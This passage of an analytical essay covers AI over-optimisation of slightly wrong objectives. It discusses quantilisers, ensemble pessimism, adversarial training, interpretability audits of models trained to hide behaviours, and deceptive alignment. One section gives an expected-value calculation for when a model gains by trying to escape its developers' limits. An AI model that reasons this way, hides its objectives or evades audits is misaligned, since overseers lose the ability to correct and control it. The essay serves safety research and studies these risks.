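The robot planner with the growing optimism is a partial counterexample. It wasn't trying to overrate its plans, but following the gradient of its own predictions still led it towards overrated ones. So besides the right motive, an agent needs to know where its judgement is unreliable, or to use a search that doesn't follow its errors. A capable agent could learn to do this, much as Liu and colleagues changed the robot's planner to make fewer refinements and compare more plans. The agent has a reason to look for such improvements,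 so this part of the reply seems right.

The reply seems less helpful if the agent values the wrong thing. Suppose the mother's training goes slightly wrong and her son comes to value challenging work. He enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades get worse. He hasn't fooled himself, and if he is careful to protect his values from self-deception, he will protect this one as well. Similarly, an AI that earned reward for making diamonds might come to value pretty, transparent rocks, and later produce vast amounts of clear quartz. The AI wouldn't consider this an error, as its designers would, because quartz is an easier way to make what it values.

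The reply therefore works well for value estimates but not for terminal objectives. Some cases fall in between. An AI that values diamonds might find a cheaper way to make them that adds a few impurities. It would then have to decide whether the product still counts as diamond, and knowing more chemistry wouldn't necessarily settle that. A careful agent might stick to clear cases, or set a purity threshold before looking at the savings. But it would be protecting its own concept of a diamond, whether or not that concept matched the reward.

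### Do slightly wrong values lead to extremes?

Another part of the reply is that values don't have to be perfect to produce good results. A person's liking for sweets consists of many small influences on their decisions, such as reaching for sweets when they see them, planning to buy some when hungry, and noticing when someone mentions them. A person who lost one of these influences would still like sweets. The remaining influences wouldn't become a defective proxy that the person pursues to a strange extreme.

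A capable model would plausibly correct errors that weaken a value or leave out one of its triggers. The boy who values challenge and the AI that values transparent rocks have a different kind of error, because their decisions depend on the wrong thing. Whether a capable model would correct its objective therefore depends on which kind of error training tends to leave.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) expects the errors to be small. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could produce a future that repeats one pleasant moment for ever. Grace replies that one could call human faces fragile on the same grounds, since a face without a nose doesn't look human. But image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace thinks that if AI learns values as well as it learns faces,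 it might carry them out better than people do.

There are two problems with applying this to a learned optimiser. First, an image generator is trained to produce typical faces, while an optimiser looks for the option with the highest score. The comparable case would be a search for the image that a face detector rates most highly, which may well find something that isn't a face. A comment on Arbital's page similarly compares Goodhart's Curse to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network give a wrong answer. Second, Grace's optimism about small errors explicitly depends on training not producing a deceptively aligned model.

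Grace also argues that "human values" cover a region instead of a single point. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future controlled by an AI with values in that region would be no worse, in expectation, than one controlled by other people, so imperfect alignment would not necessarily be disastrous. But the training reward gives one correct answer, and a model can lose a lot of reward while its values stay within that region. Grace's argument is about whether over-optimisation would be catastrophic, and a model can over-optimise without causing a catastrophe.

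### What the human case shows

Human evolution is only an analogy for training, but it is the main real example of a search process producing capable agents with objectives of their own. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies heavily on this analogy to warn that selecting for friendly behaviour may not produce friendly AI (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*).

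On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares applied the analogy to food. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what people pursued and what evolution favoured became a large one when technology improved. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) lists the book's examples as ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception, all of which would have been very hard to predict from knowing only how humans evolved.

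Contraception and sucralose show what happens when an agent understands the error in its objective. People use contraception because they know that sex can lead to pregnancy, and they buy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, because they know that sugar provides energy. Knowing why the drives for sex and sweetness evolved hasn't made people want to leave more descendants, but it has helped them satisfy those drives without the results that evolution selected for. We would expect this of terminal objectives. People do correct value estimates, though. For example, someone who takes a pill for their health will usually stop if they learn that it does nothing.

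Ice cream is a weaker example. A person learns to like ice cream by eating it, and the brain's reward system responds strongly to the taste. If we compare a person's lifetime to an AI's training, the ice cream was in the training data and the person learned what the reward system reinforced. The fault would then be in the reward system that evolution built, and an exact reward has no such fault. The example fits this argument only if we treat evolution as the training process and survival and reproduction as the reward.

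The taste for sugar and fat that evolution gave people peaks at a moderate mixture. Honey poured over animal fat contains more of both than ice cream does, and our ancestors could have made it, but there is little demand for it. At least for food, selection didn't produce a "more is better" rule like the fertiliser model's.

Most people don't push any one of their drives to its limit, although addiction is an exception. This looks like evidence that imperfect objectives don't lead to extremes, but how far it applies to AI depends on why people hold back. There are at least three possible reasons.

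The first is that people have several drives, and each becomes less urgent as they satisfy it. Suppose someone divides a budget between sweets, s, and company, c, to maximise √s + √c. They spend half on each, whether the budget is 10 or 10 million. If they maximised 1.1s + c instead, they would spend everything on sweets at any budget. Diminishing returns can therefore keep an agent balanced however powerful it becomes. But they protect only the things the agent values. If evolution's goal were a third quantity, the balanced person would spend nothing on it unless it helped them get sweets or company.

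The second is that people have limited power. They can't rewrite their own minds, and it is hard to fool everyone else for long. A comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* uses this to explain why the human desire for approval works fairly well. Pretending to be a billionaire isn't worth it, because people who try usually get caught. An AI with the same desire might be able to alter itself or deceive people in cleverer ways. Soares's food example also suggests that people sometimes held back only because they lacked the means to do otherwise. To the extent that this explains human restraint, we can't expect a more capable agent to hold back too.

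The third is reflection. Many people would refuse heroin even if they were sure they would enjoy it, because they can foresee neglecting everything else they care about. This is good evidence that an intelligent agent can recognise that one of its drives would take over, and stop that from happening. But people judge the risk by their own values. They also use reflection to decide not to have children, so reflection protects their objectives without bringing those objectives closer to evolution's.

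Caring for relatives is the best human evidence for optimism. Someone who loves their brother doesn't perfectly understand what he wants. But they can reasonably expect that, if they gradually became much more intelligent, they wouldn't use their abilities to ruin his life and would avoid becoming someone who might. Evolution selected strongly for caring about kin, as critics of this example often reply, but the feeling still works in modern conditions unlike those in which it evolved. So a blind selection process can produce concern for another person that is imperfect but fairly robust.

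This shows that such an objective is possible, but it is less clear how likely one is. The evidence that the concern would persist through a large increase in power comes mostly from introspection, since nobody has observed a person become vastly more intelligent. Evolution is also only one process, and it had no foresight. Animal breeders can see the results and change what they select for, and AI developers can do the same as long as they can tell what their models value.

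### How bad is the extreme, and would the model go there?

Arguments about slightly wrong objectives often claim both that a world optimised to the extreme for the wrong objective would be very bad and that a capable model would optimise that hard, but either claim can be true without the other.

The first claim, usually called "value fragility", is that if two agents have slightly different values, a world optimised intensely for one will be worth little to the other. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* includes the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups are similar in many ways, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would seek universal bliss, while the negative utilitarians would be satisfied with an empty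 universe.

The claim isn't true of every pair of objectives. Someone whose only goal is to have at least one paperclip would be happy in a world controlled by a paperclip maximiser, though the maximiser would not be happy in a world controlled by that person. A negative utilitarian might also be content with a world full of paperclips, as long as nothing in it could suffer.

How much optimisation it takes to do harm depends on how far the AI's values are from human values. Even a mild preference for paperclips over people would produce a world with little that people want, but that preference is very different from human values. An AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty and helpfulness would usually do the same things as one with the right idea, and a search might have to be very wide to find an option on which the two strongly disagreed.

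The second claim depends on the shape of the objective. Suppose the fertiliser model had learned "apply at least 8 units" instead of "more is better". Both objectives fit the training data perfectly. When 30 units become available, the maximiser applies all 30, but any amount from 8 to 30 satisfies the other objective equally well, so that model's choice depends on something else. It would stop at 8 if its objective also included a slight penalty for effort, or use all 30 if it included a slight reward for emptying the shed.

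Real objectives may contain parts of both kinds. A model might achieve 99% of its objective's maximum value with modest resources, and gain only the last 1% from everything else it could acquire. Its objective might cover only the current task, or rule out breaking certain rules however good the result. Each of these features would weaken the incentive for extreme optimisation, and the claim that capable models will lack them is an assumption. Grace points out that nothing can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculation is impossibly large, and that many systems could pursue a goal effectively without looking for new and strange ways to achieve it.

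A model might become more of a maximiser by noticing and removing conflicts among its own preferences. Grace accepts that there is some pressure in this direction but doubts that it always succeeds. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. These preferences form a cycle, and the agent would still have one if it tried to fix the problem by valuing oranges and pears equally.

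The part of an objective that can use the most resources can still determine what a model does with its spare power. Suppose a model can either accept the limits its developers set or try to escape them. Let s be the value of the world within those limits, measured by the model's own objective on a scale where successful escape is 1 and failed escape is 0. If escape succeeds with probability p and the model has no other reason not to try, it gains on average by trying whenever p is greater than s. A model with s = 0.99 would need a chance of success above 99%, while one with s = 0.2 would need only a chance above 20%.

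Value fragility can therefore affect both whether a model tries to optimise without limits and how bad the result would be. If the world that people would build is worth little by the model's objective, s is low and a risky attempt is worthwhile. A high s restrains the model only while escape is uncertain. Even if s is 0.99, p may rise above it as the model becomes more capable, and the last 1% is then worth pursuing even though the objective hasn't changed.

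## What could limit the effect?

Improving the reward doesn't help when the reward is already exact. This rules out the usual responses to over-optimisation, which are to collect better human ratings, write stricter automatic checks and close loopholes. In the fertiliser example, the reward correctly gives −15 for 30 units, but the finished model doesn't use it. Developers can still change which situations they train on, what they check inside the model and how much searching the model can do.

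### Limiting the search

Maier and colleagues propose limiting how hard the model searches. Cross and colleagues also recommend limiting optimisation instead of relying only on training before deployment, and they give the quantiliser as an example.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of an AI whose task is to make money on the stock market, and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would choose whichever plan made the most money. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution, a way of choosing actions that people already consider reasonably safe, such as imitating human traders. It ranks those actions by its objective and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

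Let c be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Because the quantiliser samples from a share q of the trusted distribution, it can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Therefore

expected c under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected c under the trusted distribution.

This is the same counting argument used to show that the average error among the top 1/n of options is at most n times the overall average. It holds no matter where the objective is wrong, so nobody has to find the errors first.

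Take the railway junction from Cross and colleagues, where the agent scores three outcomes correctly but gives a crash the highest score. Suppose an experienced dispatcher sends both trains straight 90% of the time, turns only train 2 in 7% of cases and only train 1 in 2.99%, and causes a crash in 0.01%. A quantiliser that uses the dispatcher as its trusted distribution gives these results:

| Top fraction q | Bits of selection | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
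|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitates the dispatcher) | 0 | 0.01% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |

A maximiser would crash the trains every time. With q at 10%, the quantiliser does slightly better than the dispatcher on average, even though it is ten times as likely to cause a crash. The best q depends on how rare the badly overrated actions are, which a developer usually won't know.

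The risk also grows with the number of decisions. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the quantiliser with q at 10% has a 63% chance of causing at least one crash, compared with about 10% for the dispatcher. The risk also depends on whether the quantiliser ranks whole plans or single steps. Ranking whole plans makes a particular sequence of steps at most ten times as likely, but separately taking the top 10% at each of ten steps can make it 10 billion times as likely.

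A quantiliser is also limited by its trusted distribution. If farmers apply between 0 and 8 units of fertiliser, a quantiliser that imitates them will never apply 30, but it will also never apply 10, even if 10 is best. If the trusted distribution includes a very rare but extremely harmful action, limiting expected harm to ten times that of the distribution may still allow too much.

Designers who write the search themselves can fairly easily build a quantiliser, which draws plans from a model of human behaviour, ranks them and chooses at random among the best. Liu and colleagues used a related idea when they kept the robot planner close to its proposed plans.

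This is much harder to do to a search that training produced, because the network may have no separate part that controls how hard it searches. Taufeeque and colleagues extended the Sokoban network's search by scaling up certain weights, so scaling them down might shorten it. But they first had to work out much of the algorithm, and a shorter search isn't the same as a random choice among reasonable plans.

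Developers could instead apply a quantiliser to the model's outputs. This doesn't help if each output already comes from a strong internal search, because the outputs are then not drawn from a trusted distribution. If a model proposes 100 plans that all use 30 units of fertiliser, a quantiliser that picks at random from the best ten will still pick a plan that uses 30 units.

Training a model to quantilise internally, for example by picking at random from its top 10% of options, is also an unsolved problem, according to a researcher on risk-averse AI who was replying to a reader of the research organisation Forethought's newsletter. An exact reward may even make this harder, because within the training range a model that always picks its best option gets more reward than one that quantilises, so training favours the maximiser.

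Developers can still limit a model's time, tools and reach after training. If no more than 12 units are available, even the model whose objective is to spread as much fertiliser as possible does no worse than it did in training. The drawback is that people often deploy a model because they want it to do more than it did in training.

### Caution about uncertain scores

A planner can also lower the most uncertain scores, an approach called pessimism. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of models that each score the same options, and measure how much their scores differ.

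*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two ways of combining the scores. The planner can use the lowest score any member gives, or the average score minus a penalty that grows with the variance between members' scores.

The first method has a simple guarantee. Let L(x) be the lowest score for option x, and suppose that for every option at least one member doesn't overrate it, so L(x) is never above the true value V(x). If a is the option with the highest L, and b is the best option, then

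V(a) ≥ L(a) ≥ L(b).

The result is therefore never worse than the planner predicted. The planner's loss is at most V(b) − L(b), the amount by which the ensemble underestimates the value of the best option, b.

For example, suppose each member estimates the value of fertiliser as x − k·x²/20, where k = 1 is correct. The member with the highest k always gives the lowest score, so it determines the choice. With 30 units available:

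| Highest k in the ensemble | Amount chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −15 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.75 |

One correct member is enough, however many others are wrong, as long as none is too cautious. An overcautious member reduces the value achieved but prevents the disaster.

Using the lowest score in an ensemble gives protection that depends on the members making different mistakes. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses this method when training language models on preferences, and treats each member's implied reward as an independent estimate of the true reward. Suppose five members each overrate a random 10% of the worthless options. If their errors are independent, all five overrate only 1 in 100,000 of these options, and finding one takes about 17 bits of search, compared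 with about 3 for a single member. But if the members trained on the same data and all overrate the same 1% of worthless options, finding one takes only about 7 bits, and adding more members doesn't help.

Caution can also sacrifice fairly little, because the benefits of searching further shrink quickly in simple cases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses best-of-N sampling and pessimistic selection in a model where the true score is a weighted sum of normally distributed features. Even with perfect knowledge of the true scores, the best of N samples is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Raising N from 1,000 to a million increases this average by only 50%. A planner that ignored its most extreme scores would lose relatively little in this model, though it could lose more if very good options were more common than a normal distribution predicts.

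Pessimism suits value estimates because they are predictions that a planner can be unsure about, but a terminal objective isn't a prediction. A model that wants to spread fertiliser can be almost certain how much it will spread by applying 30 units. If it trained an ensemble to predict that amount, the members would agree, and pessimism would only help it avoid plans that might leave some fertiliser unspread.

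Pessimism can help with a learned objective only if the model aims at the training reward and accounts for the possibility that it is wrong about that reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe something similar, which they call "corrigible alignment", where the model's objective points to its own representation of the training reward. They doubt that training would easily produce it, because the model must represent the reward before its objective can point to it, and a model that represents the reward may become deceptively aligned instead.

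Developers could also combine several trained models and carry out only plans that all of them rate highly. This could catch one model's wrong terminal objective if the others had learned different objectives and rated plans honestly. It would fail if the same gap in the training data had given all of them the same wrong objective.

### Training on harder situations

Developers can also try to prevent the wrong objective from forming. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this with an adversary that picks the training situations where the model has the most regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the model earns. Picking the situations with the lowest reward can fail because some of them may be impossible for any model. Suppose the adversary can choose a flooded field, where every amount of fertiliser earns −20, or a normal field with 30 units available. A model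 that applies as much as it can earns −20 on the flooded field and −15 on the normal one. An adversary that minimises reward keeps choosing the flooded field, where the model can't learn anything. Regret is zero there and 20 on the normal field, so an adversary that maximises regret chooses the normal field, which exposes the wrong objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirm that training on the lowest-reward situations can leave a wrong goal in place when some situations offer little reward to any model.

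If the adversary falls short of the highest possible regret, the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the shortfall. But an adversary that can't offer more than 8 units can't expose the fertiliser model's objective.

The method probably failed in the keys-and-chests task because of how the adversary estimated the maximum possible reward. It used the highest reward the model had ever earned in each level, but the model rarely earned a high reward by chance in levels with many keys and few chests.

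Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI does, because more capable systems should also make better adversaries. This is an advantage over a fixed set of training situations. But a more capable model can also find more unusual plans after training, so the adversary has to find those plans first, and developers have to be able to simulate the plans' results safely.

Another approach is to influence which objective the model learns from the same situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Starace (2023), who described the task to the agent in ordinary language. The hope is that an agent that reads "reach the cheese" will be less likely to learn "go to the corner", even if the cheese is nearly always there.

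### Correction after deployment

Developers may be unable to produce the important situations before deployment. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues refer to another approach, studied by Trinh and others in 2024, in which an agent detects that a situation is unfamiliar and can give up some reward to ask an expert what to do. Asking would be worthwhile for the fertiliser model the first time it had 30 units, since the wrong choice is worth 20 less than the best one.

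With over-optimisation, the field, the weather and the crop can all be ordinary, and only the plan is unusual, because the model searched longer for it. A detector therefore has to check plans as well as situations. It also can't depend on the model's own objective. If that objective is to spread fertiliser, the model gains nothing by asking someone who will tell it to stop at 10 units, so asking would have to be a habit from training or a check that runs outside the model.

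Developers can also keep scoring the model's actions after deployment and retrain it when results get worse. An exact reward ensures that these scores are correct, but they may come too late. Suppose crops take months to grow and the model treats 100 fields before the first harvest. If it applies 30 units to each field, it loses 2,000 compared with the best choice before anyone learns of the mistake, whereas it would lose only 20 by treating one field and waiting for the result. Starting small limits harm that shows up in the first field, but not harm that is irreversible or appears only at a large scale.

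### Reading the objective

If researchers could read a model's objective directly, they could compare it with the reward before deployment. Hubinger and colleagues point to an earlier method that plots a learned reward against the true reward for the same behaviour. A line that always rises suggests that the two agree on which behaviour is better. For the fertiliser model, the line rises up to 10 units and then turns back, which suggests that the two disagree beyond that point.

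Comparing the model's internal score with the exact reward would be safer than testing its behaviour, because researchers could check how the model scores 30 units without letting it apply them. They would still have to think of trying 30 units, and they would first have to find the internal score. That is difficult even in the Sokoban network, and nobody has found a stable objective of this kind in a large language model.

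Developers could also select models during training based on their internals. Hubinger and colleagues mention training processes that would reason about a model's internals or even prove properties of them. The main danger they describe is that such a process might have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them. Building that process might require training it with another one, which could have the same problem.

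So far, researchers have mostly tested whether they can find problems that other researchers put in a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and was further trained not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

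| Tool given to the investigator, besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts where the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts where the model's answer begins with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

A second AI model wrote the prompts for the three successful tools. Without that model, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the investigator, which might seldom use the tool, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or fail to turn it into the right guess.

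With the best tool, the investigator found the behaviour in over 80% of attempts when the model had learned it from documents describing it. The gains were much smaller when the model had learned it from example conversations, and largely disappeared when that model had also received the stronger training against confessing. This fits the concern that training a model against a detection method can make a problem harder to find without removing it.

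A wrong objective that leads to over-optimisation could be harder to find than these behaviours. Flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, but the fertiliser model does nothing wrong until more than 10 units are available. An investigator who only asks questions would have to describe that situation and get the model to respond as it would if the situation were real. But the model may not have been trained to hide its objective, and it might answer that more fertiliser is better.

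Tools that read internal activity have improved recently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to put internal activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI investigators using this tool also did better than the baselines at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

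In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find behaviours the training had added. Comparisons like this are less useful if the model already had the objective before the additional training.

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer makes fully explaining neural networks its main goal. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it. Translating internal activity into text has worked better than trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translation tools. But Lindsey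 says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

This change of focus helps with some cases of over-optimisation more than others. A monitor that detects deception or awareness of a test could catch a model that plans to alter its recorded score. It might not catch the model that applies 30 units, because that model isn't deceiving anyone and may have no suspicious-looking thoughts. To predict that failure, researchers would need to know how the model ranks options it hasn't met yet, which is closer to the full explanation that has proved difficult.

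### Avoiding learned search

A model that doesn't search can't over-optimise in this way, so developers could try to prevent learned search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting each model to a narrow task. Many specialised services might together do the work of one general system, and each would face less variety and so gain less from search. They also suggest avoiding tasks that require predicting people, because people often plan, and a model that learns to represent planning might use the same process to make its own decisions.

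A network trained on a narrow task can still learn to plan, as the Sokoban network did from a single puzzle game. Narrow training also conflicts with how developers build leading language models, which they train on a very wide range of tasks so that one model can do all of them.

Designers can write the search themselves and train only the function that scores the options. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to reduce the pressure towards learned search, because a network gains less from developing its own search when the built-in one is stronger. Designers can also count the steps of a search they wrote, compare its predictions with results, and add a quantiliser or an ensemble.

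But the search still optimises a learned score, as the robot planner's search did. Over-optimisation depends on how accurate the score is for the highest-ranked plans, and on whether designers stop the search before it reaches plans that are scored wrongly.

Building a search into the system may not stop the network from learning to search as well. The chess engine Leela has a built-in search, but its network still learned to look ahead by itself, presumably because this helped it predict which moves the built-in search would choose.
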